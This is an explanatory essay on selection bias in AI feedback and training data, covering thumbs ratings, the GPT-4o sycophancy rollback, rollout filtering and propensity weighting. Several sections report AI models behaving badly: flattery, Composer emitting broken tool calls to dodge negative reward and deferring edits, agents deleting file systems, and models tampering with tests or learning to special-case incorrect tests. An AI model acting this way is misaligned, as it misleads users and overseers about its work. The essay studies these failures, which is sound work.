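| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

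The paper's abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points over this range, but the detailed results start at 2.5. Reweighting by topic corrects for people rating more often in some topics than in others, but not for dissatisfied users rating more often within a topic. At a limit of 10, all four models without prior knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points.

The model was given two rough guesses as prior knowledge, that about 7 percent of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to leave one. Neither guess is about the quality of the answers. But the simulation drew its response rates from a range whose midpoint is also 7 percent, so the first guess was very good. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, the second guess was wrong and the model did worse than the plain average.

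Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can base the guesses on its own counts of thumbs, but this still requires an assumption about how many users are satisfied. When thumbs-down are twice as common as thumbs-up, dissatisfied users are 0.9 times as likely as satisfied users to rate if 30 percent of users are satisfied, and 4.7 times as likely if 70 percent are. The researchers reply that the margins on their guesses are wide enough to allow for this. The resulting estimates also have wide margins. At a limit of 10, the estimated share of satisfied users ranged from 38 to 72 percent. In 50 repetitions, the range always included the true value, though the central estimate was too low in 45 of them.

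Testing the models on held-out ratings would not have shown which one to trust. A model that assumed equal response rates within each topic predicted those ratings almost as well as the best model, but its estimate of true quality was off by 26 points.

Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a real deployment in which the ratings suggested a quality of 34 percent and the true figure was 83 percent. Both numbers come from a 2025 filing that Morandi co-wrote. They call the 83 percent "recovered", which suggests that it is a corrected estimate rather than a direct measurement. A gap this large would require dissatisfied users to be about 9.5 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

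### Mostly positive ratings

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73 to 76 percent of the user ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in its sample from the last three months of 2024 were positive. By late 2025 the share was about 84 percent. These figures seem at first to contradict the assumption that dissatisfied users rate more often.

If 90 percent of users were satisfied, satisfied users outnumbered dissatisfied ones nine to one. Three positive ratings for every negative one would then mean that dissatisfied users were three times as likely to rate. If only half were satisfied, the same ratings would mean that satisfied users were three times as likely to rate. The share of positive ratings alone therefore isn't enough to tell which group was more likely to rate. For Claude, the assumption that dissatisfied users were more likely to rate is right only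 if more than about three quarters of users were satisfied in late 2024.

The odds of a positive rating roughly doubled between December 2024 and October 2025, and this rise is just as ambiguous. Claude's answers may have improved, or dissatisfied users may have become half as likely to rate. Sharma and colleagues warn that raters are self-selected and may have changed over time. For example, as models get better at routine tasks, fewer people may report simple failures, so other kinds of conversation would make up more of the sample.

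The researchers also used a language model to flag conversations that might lead users to believe something false, or to hand over a moral judgement or personal decision to the chatbot. Flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, even when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice, for instance by sending a message it wrote for them. These users often said they regretted it. Someone who rates advice right after reading it doesn't yet know how it will turn out, so many ratings will miss this kind of regret.

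Selection could also explain part of the difference, if pleased users are especially likely to rate emotional conversations. The researchers had no ratings of alternative answers to the same messages, which would have made the comparison clearer. They also tested a standard Anthropic reward model on 360 invented prompts, and selecting the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of such behaviour much. A bias in raw ratings does not necessarily carry over to a reward model trained on other data.

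### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the chatbot's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

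The tests before release did not stop the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and a trial with a small number of users gave favourable results. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so they partly rely on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. If that feedback favours flattery, a flattering model will also do better in the trial.

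This account is good evidence that a reward based on ratings helped weaken a check on flattery, but it does not separate the effect of who rated from the effect of what raters like. Suppose 80 percent of the ratings on flattering answers are positive, compared with 60 percent on candid ones. Users may enjoy flattery more. Or they may like both kinds of answer 60 percent of the time, but pleased users may be 2.7 times as likely as displeased ones to rate a flattering answer, and equally likely to rate a candid one. OpenAI could test which explanation is right by asking randomly chosen users to rate both kinds of answer, much as the Yahoo! researchers did with songs. If most of those asked replied and they still preferred flattery, correcting for selection would not remove the problem.

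In Meta's experiment with hearts, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, then randomly assigned users to them.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed the same, but adding a third goal reduced helpfulness, which fits OpenAI's explanation. The goodbyes suggest a selection effect. People often add a heart as they end a conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye too early, in one case in reply to a greeting. Users tend to react when a conversation ends, but saying goodbye doesn't make the answer better. Random assignment shows that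 the training caused the extra hearts, but not how many of them reflect greater satisfaction.

### How a small tilt grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. If a user states a false belief and raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 55 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the agreeing answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2.

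Training then increases the probability of each answer in proportion to exp(β × reward), where a larger β means that training pushes harder towards high rewards. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers another, then

new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(β × reward gap)

Suppose the original model agrees 20 percent of the time. With the same rater preference throughout, the trained model will agree 23 percent of the time when β is 1, 65 percent when β is 10, and 93 percent when β is 20. Selective recording could create the tilt towards agreement in the data even if people had no preference for it. If users are evenly split, but those who choose the agreeing answer are 1.22 times as likely to submit their choice, 55 percent of the submitted choices will favour agreement.

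Another way to use a reward model is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so even a tiny gap can have a large effect. If 20 percent of a system's answers agree with the user, and every one of those scores slightly higher than every answer that corrects the user, picking the best of four raises the rate of agreement to 59 percent.

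A preference for agreement in most comparisons does not always have this result. Suppose agreement wins 60 percent of the time against 90 percent of corrections, but only 1 percent of the time against the remaining 10 percent, which are outstanding. Agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, but corrections have a higher average reward because the outstanding ones score so far above agreement. Mild training pressure would then make the model agree less.

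Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. As the theory predicts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the model agree more often on these prompts and less often on the others. Across all the prompts, a version trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users' errors more often than the version before that training.

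The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with false claims, just large enough to keep agreement from increasing. In the simplified example, the penalty is 0.2. Applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when a user only hints at a belief, and the researchers did not test the penalty in training. They also conjecture that the tilt is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person shares the mistaken belief. They did not test this either, but thumbs ratings in a chatbot do come from the people who wrote the prompts.

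### Who shares conversations

Developers outside the large companies often rely on public collections of chats, and the timing of consent affects what these contain. ShareGPT consists of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to publish after seeing the answers, so they could share the impressive or funny ones and leave out the dull failures. WildChat offered free access to a chatbot to users who first agreed to be recorded. A bad answer could not affect whether that conversation was recorded, though it might stop the user from coming back. The people who accept such an offer may also differ from paying customers. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser plugin that lets volunteers contribute their chats and rate whole conversations or, in one interface, individual answers.

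*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) describes how researchers turn such logs into training data. One project builds pairs of better and worse answers from the conversations, and another labels each answer with a level of user satisfaction. Both must infer the user's opinion from what the user wrote next. A user who wrote nothing more may have found the answer perfect or useless.

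Even explicit comments can be hard to use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls them a noisy learning signal and includes a message that praises an answer, then asks the model to continue from step 17. Li and colleagues split such messages into parts. Corrections essential to any good answer change the model's default behaviour, while optional requests, such as for an analogy about kitchens, apply only in suitable contexts. Ambiguous or conflicting comments lead to no change. This keeps the model from learning from misread comments, but if some users express themselves less clearly, the model will learn less from them.

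### Ties and disagreements

Side-by-side comparisons lose information when two answers seem equally good. The basic Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for ties, so developers must drop them, split them between the answers or use a more complicated formula. Suppose 100 people compare two answers, and 80 see no difference, 12 prefer A and 8 prefer B. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 60 percent of the time and its reward is 0.41 higher than B's. If each tie counts as half a win for both, A wins 52 percent of the time and the gap is only 0.08. With β at 10, training would multiply the odds of answers like A by 58 in the first case and by 2.2 in the second. A difference that most people didn't notice could dominate the model's style.

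Majority votes have a similar effect. If 60 percent of people want a gentle reply to bad news and 40 percent want a blunt one, the gentle reply will win nearly every vote with enough raters, and the reward model will learn that almost nobody wants bluntness. Keeping only the comparisons on which all raters agree would remove the topic from the data.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews evidence that disagreement among raters often reflects their beliefs and backgrounds. In one study it cites, models that kept each rater's judgements separate could outperform models trained on majority votes in subjective tasks. The paper also points out that averaging over more raters cancels independent errors but not a bias that the raters share. Its hypothesis that stressful working conditions create such a bias among paid raters has not yet been tested.

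## What happens when a training system discards some of a model's own attempts?

Much of the data for training a language model now comes from the model itself. A training system gives the model a task, such as a mathematics problem or a bug to fix, and the model makes several attempts. The system scores them and updates the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The updated model then makes the next attempts. The system discards some attempts without using them in an update, and because the loop runs many times, the model can adapt to the rule for discarding them.

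### From attempt to update

In each round the system picks a batch of tasks and usually generates a group of attempts at each, often 8 or 16. As Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, the score may come from an automatic checker, a reward model or human judgements. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

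advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct and score 1 while the other six score 0, each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

An attempt that the system discards has no effect on the update. The system may discard an attempt because it took too long, crashed, or received a score that adds no information, or because training on every attempt would use too much memory. Speed matters a great deal because generating attempts takes roughly 70 to over 90 percent of the time for each update, according to earlier measurements that Gholipour and colleagues cite.

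### Short attempts finish first

Attempts vary widely in length. In *DORA* (2026), Hu, Liu and colleagues found that the longest 1 percent of answers were more than ten times as long as the median. At one point in training, the longest answer had 30,720 tokens and the average one 3,536. A system that waits for the longest answer leaves most of its processors idle, so many systems now work asynchronously, updating the model as soon as enough attempts have finished while the others continue.

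Suppose such a system works on 100 attempts at a time and starts a new one whenever one finishes. Half of all attempts take one minute and half take ten. Fifty short attempts finish after one minute, about 25 more after two, and so on. Just before the ten-minute mark, about 100 attempts have finished, all of them short, and nearly all the attempts still running are long. An update on the first 100 finished attempts would therefore use only short ones. If the system discards nothing, it uses the long attempts in later updates and the shares even out.

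*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), a report on the model of that name, describes this early bias. The model's training system limits how many attempts from each dataset can run at once, which stops datasets with short answers from filling the batches. It can also discard some of the short attempts that finish early, to keep the model from overfitting to very short answers.

The Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a batch of mostly short attempts could teach the model a false link between length and reward. Before the first update, the training system generates several batches' worth of attempts so that the long ones have time to finish. It then sorts the finished attempts by length, divides them into bins and draws one from each bin, so that every batch covers the full range of lengths. The report describes both steps without a test of how much they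 help.

Slow attempts remain at a disadvantage in both systems. The model changes while a slow attempt is running, so the opening comes from an older version. Both systems ignore tokens from versions that are too old. Upstage's system also drops the whole attempt if too small a share of its tokens is recent.

### Dropping the slow attempts

Some systems start more attempts than they need and discard whatever is unfinished when the batch is full. This makes the bias towards short attempts permanent. Suppose a model solves a problem 20 percent of the time with a short answer and 60 percent of the time with a long one, and the system drops all the long answers. GRPO compares the short answers only with one another, so their advantages add up to zero. The model may get better at short answers, but the update contains no evidence that long answers work better.

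Hu, Liu and colleagues argue that dropping slow attempts throws away the most useful ones. GRPO learns most from tasks on which about half the attempts succeed, because the scores vary most there. In their logs, answers to such tasks were about a quarter longer than answers to the easiest ones. The hardest tasks had the longest answers of all, but their scores varied much less. The researchers did not train a model without the slow attempts, so they did not measure the harm directly.

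The DORA training system keeps every attempt. It runs several versions of the model side by side, and an unfinished attempt continues under the version that started it and joins a later update. To keep attempts from getting too old, DORA limits how many versions can be active and retires a version only after collecting all of its attempts. Over 100 updates, the model's average reward closely followed that of a system that waits for every attempt to finish, while DORA processed up to 2.12 times as many tokens per second.

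Training on late attempts could have its own drawback. In the DORA logs, attempts from the current version of the model were right 58.9 percent of the time, and attempts from the previous version 55.6 percent. The researchers attribute the whole gap to selection, since harder problems take longer and so finish late. When they sorted the problems into four levels of difficulty, the gap within each level was at most 0.6 points. But they measured difficulty by the success rate of the same attempts, so the rates within a level were bound to be similar. Their finding that the model improved by only about 0.11 points per update is more convincing, because it means that being one version behind can explain very little of a 3.3-point gap.

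Discarding much older attempts can help, because they can damage training. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops an attempt, whatever its score, if the current model's probabilities for its tokens have moved too far, on average, from those of the version that wrote it. Accuracy levelled off after about 4,000 updates without this rule, but was still improving with it.

They also found that length can distort an update even when every attempt is used. If each token has equal weight, a failed attempt with 3,000 tokens counts three times as much as a successful one with 1,000. In one of their runs with equal token weights, answers grew until 45 percent of them hit the length limit. Averaging within each attempt first, so that every attempt counts equally, prevented this.

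### Filters that look at the score

If every attempt at a task gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the group teaches the model nothing. With success probability p and G independent attempts, this happens with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If a model solves a task 90 percent of the time, the probability that all eight attempts in a group get the same score is 43 percent. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such groups make up about half of a typical batch. A common remedy, dynamic sampling, discards these groups and keeps drawing tasks until the batch is full of groups with mixed scores.

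Dynamic sampling selects on the outcome, yet it leaves the direction of the average update unchanged. The discarded groups would have added zero, so the sum over the kept groups equals the sum over all the groups drawn. The number drawn, N, varies, but the system decides when to stop using only the groups it has already seen. For sums of this kind, Wald's identity gives:

expected sum over kept groups = E[N] × average update from one randomly drawn task

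The right-hand side is the ordinary update multiplied by a number. If half of all groups have mixed scores, the system draws about twice as many tasks as it keeps, and the update is about twice as large as the ordinary one. In tests on three models, dynamic sampling needed 2.4 to 2.9 times as many attempts as plain GRPO for the same number of updates, and its accuracy was 1.6 to 1.7 points higher.

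The argument works only if the discarded groups contribute nothing. Suppose the score also includes a penalty for length, but the filter checks only whether answers are right. A group of eight right answers of different lengths would then have unequal scores, and discarding it would lose information about length. The argument also fails if an asynchronous system fills the batch with whichever mixed groups finish first, because slow tasks will be underrepresented.

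Okonkwo and colleagues show that selecting groups by how many attempts succeeded generally changes what the training optimises. For example, keeping only groups with one to three successes out of eight gives hard tasks more weight, which a developer may want. Their own method is designed to favour tasks of a chosen difficulty, and it beat dynamic sampling by 1.1 to 1.2 points with about half as many attempts.

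Other filters choose among the attempts at a single task. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) proposes PODS, a method that generates many attempts, or "rollouts", and trains on the subset whose scores vary most. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the subset contains equal numbers of each where possible. If 8 of 64 attempts are right and the system keeps 16, it keeps all 8 right ones and 8 of the 56 wrong ones. The recording propensity is then 100 percent for a right attempt and 14 percent for a wrong one.

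An imbalance like this would ruin an estimate of the success rate, but it does less harm here because PODS recalculates the advantages from the attempts it keeps. For right-or-wrong scores, the average GRPO update from one task works out as

√(p(1 − p)) × (average change that favours right attempts − average change that favours wrong ones)

where p is the share of right attempts among those used. The filter raises p from one eighth to one half, and the square root from 0.33 to 0.5. It doesn't affect the part in brackets, so the update for this task has the same direction and is 1.5 times as long. A task with half its attempts right would have had a factor of 0.5 anyway. The combined update for a batch can therefore change direction, because tasks that the model rarely solves now count for more. With graded scores, PODS drops the middling attempts, which can change the direction even for a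 single task.

Training on a random subset of the attempts would give the same average update as ordinary training with that many attempts. Keeping only the highest-scoring attempts can make the model considerably worse, according to Xu, Savani and colleagues, because it removes negative feedback. If attempts were scored only as right or wrong and enough were right, all the kept attempts would have the same score, and the model would learn nothing from them under GRPO. PODS reached plain GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster on mathematics and chemistry questions, partly because updating on fewer attempts takes less time.

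### Cutting attempts short at random

A system can also save computation by training on only the first part of each attempt. Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, do this without biasing the update. The model finishes every attempt and receives its full score, but the update stops at a random cutoff. If ξₜ is the probability that the update includes token t, and gₜ is what that token would contribute, the system divides the contribution by ξₜ whenever it includes the token. The average contribution is then

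ξₜ × (gₜ / ξₜ) + (1 − ξₜ) × 0 = gₜ

A token that the system includes a quarter of the time gets four times the weight when it appears. This is inverse propensity weighting, and it is unusually easy here because the system sets the inclusion probabilities itself, so they are known exactly.

The random cutoff adds noise, increasing the variance of a token's contribution by (1/ξₜ − 1) × gₜ², or three times gₜ² in this example. Hwang and Kim limit the noise by including tokens more often where the final result is still uncertain. In their tests, accuracy was comparable to that of methods that train on whole attempts. Weighting could not help if a system dropped every attempt over a time limit, just as it could not help with the delivery robot's unrecorded crashes.

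### Cursor's broken tool calls

In the cases so far, the model did not set the rule for discarding attempts, but its behaviour can determine which attempts the rule applies to. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report an example in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer is the coding model in Cursor, a code editor. Cursor's developer trains it partly by turning users' responses to its work into rewards, and can release an updated version as often as every five hours.

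Cursor's Composer model calls tools that read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so those examples never received a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to emit broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and the model has a 20 percent chance of success. Trying earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average. A discarded attempt adds nothing to the update, which has the same effect as a reward of zero, and zero is higher than −0.6. Training therefore makes the model more likely to produce a broken call, which gets the attempt discarded.

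| Chance of success | Average reward for trying | Broken call, if discarded | Broken call, if counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |

With these rewards, a broken call has a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance of success is below 50 percent. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken tool calls as negative examples. With that change, trying is the better choice in the table whenever the chance of success is above zero.

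The incentive depends on what the system subtracts from the rewards. If it subtracts the average reward of the kept attempts at the same task, trying also averages zero, and a broken call no longer has an advantage. But a real user's request usually produces only one attempt, so there are no others at the same task to compare it with. If the system instead subtracts an average over all tasks, say +0.4, trying the hard task comes out at −1.0 and the advantage of a broken call grows.

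The filtered data would also have made the model look more capable. Suppose it faces 100 easy tasks, of which it can solve 90, and 100 hard ones, of which it can solve 20. If it tries them all, it solves 110 and its recorded success rate is 55 percent. If it breaks its tool calls on all the hard tasks, it solves only 90, but its recorded rate rises to 90 percent.

Jackson and colleagues describe a second, subtler case. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. These conversations stayed in the training data, and only the outcome of the edit was missing. Some of the questions were useful, because ambiguous requests need clarifying. But the reward never began to favour editing again, however rare edits became, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply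 without intervention. The team noticed the trend while monitoring training and changed the reward to stabilise it.

The team argues that training on real use makes such tricks easier to catch, because users who want to get something done will complain. That is plausible for the clarifying questions, but a complaint about a broken tool call could not affect training while the system was discarding those examples.

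Crashes raise the same problem. DeepSeek-AI's agents sometimes deleted critical files or even the whole file system during training, and its system counts crashes the agent caused as failed attempts. Upstage's system excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in the computing environment. If more than half of a group's attempts remain valid, it copies some of them to restore the group's size. Otherwise, it discards the group. Both policies make sense, but Upstage's depends on identifying the cause correctly. If the system misclassified crashes the model caused as environment faults, the model could learn to crash on hard tasks.

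### What an outcome filter leaves behind

Developers often filter attempts by outcome before training a model to imitate them. One danger is that bad attempts slip through. *Countdown-Code* (2026) examines this with mathematical puzzles in which a model can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the test that checks the answer. A small fraction of tampering attempts in the training data was enough to teach models to tamper.

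Even a perfect filter may not stop a model from learning to cheat. Azarbal, Gillioz and TurnTrout tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that included an incorrect test case, along with an instruction that encouraged it to pass the tests by cheating. A solution counted as cheating if it contained a special case just for the incorrect test. The researchers generated ten solutions per problem and selected only honest ones, which left 146 examples. They then trained models on these examples without the instruction to cheat. Although every example ended in an honest solution, the training could make a model cheat more.

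This probably happened because the filter checked only the final code, while the model also learned from the reasoning before it. The model mentioned a test case in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32 percent, and noted that a test was wrong in 20 percent. As a hypothetical example, suppose the instruction makes a model think about passing the tests in 60 of 100 attempts, and it cheats in 30 of those. Removing the cheats leaves 70 attempts, and 30 of them, or 43 percent, still contain that thinking. If the usual rate is 10 percent, training on the filtered set will raise that rate.

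Training on the same examples made GPT-4o cheat more, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheat less. Every model still cheated more than it did after standard training, which used the same instruction to generate the examples and to train on them. This suggests that honest endings reduce cheating while suspicious reasoning increases it, and that the reasoning has more effect when a model rarely cheats.

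Some labels may have been wrong, since a language model did the first check. The researchers searched the examples by hand, found two or three cheats that it had missed, and removed them. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where no judgement was necessary. A commenter suggested that the filter might have removed the problems that invite cheating, leaving those where a model at most thinks about cheating. Drawing ten solutions per problem makes this less likely, because even a problem that invites cheating will often yield an honest solution.

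The examples may also carry subtle patterns, unrelated to their meaning, that only similar models pick up. The results across several models make this less likely to be the whole explanation, though all of those models came from OpenAI. Training on the final code without the reasoning would test this more directly, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that such a test would be valuable.

Later work that Azarbal describes reverses the procedure. The model generates attempts under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, and the system then trains it on those attempts under more permissive instructions, so that any good habits in the reasoning carry over instead.

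## How does propensity weighting correct for selection?

If a log contains only one in four of B's failures, an analyst can count each recorded failure four times. This is inverse propensity weighting, which Hwang and Kim used on tokens, applied to whole episodes. Weights based on the recording propensity correct for missing episodes, while weights based on the action propensity correct for the behaviour policy choosing some actions more or less often than a new policy would. A log can need either set of weights, both, or neither.

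### Weighting for missing episodes

Suppose that N episodes happened. Episode i had the outcome Yᵢ and the recording propensity kᵢ, and Rᵢ is 1 if the episode reached the log and 0 if it didn't. The weighted estimate of the average outcome is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ Rᵢ × Yᵢ / kᵢ

If every kᵢ is known and above zero, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. The proof takes two lines:

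expected contribution of episode i = kᵢ × (Yᵢ / kᵢ) + (1 − kᵢ) × 0 = Yᵢ

expected estimate = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ = true average outcome

Horvitz and Thompson published this estimator in 1952 for use in surveys. They showed that a survey can select people with different probabilities and still give unbiased results, as long as those probabilities are known and non-zero (de Waal and Scholtus, 2023, *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*). Someone working with a log often has to estimate these probabilities, which a survey designer sets in advance.

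In the running example, B succeeded in 500 of 1,000 attempts, and the log contains all the successes but only 125 of the failures. Each success has a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 4. The 125 failures then count as 500, so B's estimated success rate falls from 80 percent to the correct 50 percent.

The weights must account for whatever affected an attempt's chance of being recorded. An analyst who knew only that 625 of B's 1,000 attempts reached the log might give every record a weight of 1/0.625, or 1.6. B would then have 800 weighted successes and 200 weighted failures. The total would be right, but the success rate would still be 80 percent, because successes and failures get the same weight.

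Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, tested the method on a complete, partly simulated set of film ratings, so they could calculate the true errors. They revealed about 5 percent of the ratings, with probabilities they set themselves, and compared two sets of predictions. The first predicted five stars for some one-star films, and the second predicted five stars for the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. The complete-case estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked better. On average, the weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

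### Weighting for a different policy

Now suppose that the log is complete, but the developer wants to know how well a new policy π would do. Each of the n records gets a weight equal to the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the action propensity:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | sᵢ)] × rᵢ

where rᵢ is the reward. The proof is similar. For a record in state s,

expected contribution = Σ π₀(a | s) × [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)] × Q(s, a) = Σ π(a | s) × Q(s, a)

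where the sums run over the actions. The right-hand side is the new policy's average outcome in that state. The behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the new policy might take, and the recorded state must include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. If doctors chose treatments partly by a frailty they didn't record, these weights would not remove the confounding.

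In the complete log of 2,000 attempts, the behaviour policy chose A and B equally often. To evaluate a policy that would choose A 90 percent of the time, an analyst gives A's records a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and B's a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimate is (1.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 500) / 2,000, or 59 percent, which is correct.

Action weights correct only for how often the log's policy chose each action, and recording weights correct only for missing failures, so a log with both problems needs the two weights multiplied together. A recorded failure with B would then get a weight of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

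### Controlling large weights

Weighting makes estimates noisier. Suppose the new policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy took 10 percent of the time, so each matching episode has a weight of 10. If two of ten logged episodes happen to match and both succeed, the estimated success rate is 20/10, or 200 percent.

Self-normalized weighting divides by the total weight instead of the number of episodes:

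estimate = Σ wᵢ rᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This gives 100 percent in the example, and the estimate always stays within the range of the observed outcomes. It has a small bias, but the bias disappears as the log grows. For another flawed set of predictions in the film experiment, self-normalizing cut the standard deviation of the error estimate from 0.031 to 0.012, but it gave no consistent benefit for a measure of ranking quality. Self-normalizing also helps when the number of missing episodes is unknown, because the sum of the recording weights estimates N.

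Clipping replaces any weight above a limit M with M. A lower limit reduces the variance but increases the bias (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015, *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*). With a limit of 2, B's 125 recorded failures would count as 250, and its estimated success rate would be 500/750, or 67 percent.

A doubly robust estimator combines weights with a model r̂ that predicts outcomes:

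estimate = (1/n) × Σ [r̂(sᵢ, π) + wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̂(sᵢ, aᵢ))]

Here r̂(s, π) is the predicted outcome averaged over the new policy's actions. The model supplies a prediction for every episode, and the weighted records correct its errors. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, show that the bias is the average, over the new policy's actions, of

(1 − true propensity / estimated propensity) × (predicted outcome − true expected outcome)

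The doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are right. Suppose an action succeeds 60 percent of the time and has a propensity of 0.4, but the analyst estimates these as 70 percent and 0.5. For a policy that always takes this action, the model alone is off by 10 points, weighting alone by 12, and the doubly robust estimate by 2.

The doubly robust estimate is usually less noisy too, because the weights multiply the model's errors instead of the whole reward. Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine classification datasets that they had turned into decision logs. Weighting and the doubly robust method were both unbiased, and the doubly robust method had lower variance. The model alone was much more biased.

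Doubly robust estimation does not help if the outcome model and the propensity model are wrong for the same reason. If an analyst fits both to B's records without allowing for the effect of the outcome on recording, the outcome model predicts 80 percent and every weight is 1.6. The correction is proportional to 500 × 0.2 − 125 × 0.8, which is zero, so the estimate stays at 80 percent. Errors in the two models can also magnify each other. If the true propensity is three times the estimated one, the doubly robust estimate has twice the bias of the outcome model alone.

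### Long episodes

For an episode with several steps, the action weight is a product of one ratio per step:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / π₀(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / π₀(a₂ | s₂)] × …

Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two equally likely actions at each of 20 steps, and the new policy has one fixed choice in each state. A logged episode matches the new policy throughout with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, and its weight is then about a million. All other episodes have a weight of zero. A log of 10,000 episodes has about a 1 percent chance of containing a match. The estimate is about 105 times the matching episode's return if there is one, and zero otherwise. These estimates are right on average, but any single one is useless. Self-normalizing the weights would give the matching episode's return, or no estimate if there is no match.

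Per-decision weighting reduces the problem by multiplying each reward by only the ratios up to its own step, since later actions can't affect earlier rewards. In the example, the first reward has a weight of 0 or 2, and only the last has a weight of 0 or a million. Per-decision weighting therefore helps most when rewards come early.

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments and found that none was best overall. It measured how often each method came within 10 percent of the best one. The most reliable pure weighting method, a self-normalized version of per-decision weighting, did so 4.7 percent of the time. Fitted Q evaluation, which uses bootstrapping and no weights, did so 23.7 percent of the time, and a hybrid of the two approaches did so 30 percent of the time. Long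 episodes hurt every method, especially those that use weights. When the behaviour policy had to be estimated and the estimate was poor, weighting and hybrid methods did worse than simple methods without weights.

Those tests used logs with no missing episodes. If a log leaves out crashes, fitted Q evaluation will overestimate the value of the robot's shortcut, just as Q-learning did.

### Zero, wrong and very small propensities

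The proof fails when an action's propensity is zero, because the action never appears in the log and so contributes nothing to the estimate, however often it is repeated. Suppose a new policy would show 30 percent of users a film that the logging policy never showed. The ordinary weighted estimate counts the film's reward as zero. The self-normalized estimate in effect gives it the average reward of the new policy's other choices, which may look more plausible but is no better supported by evidence. An average action weight far from 1 is one warning sign, and here the average would be about 0.7.

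Propensities that are wrong but above zero also cause bias. A bound in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* includes the average of

|1 − true propensity / estimated propensity|

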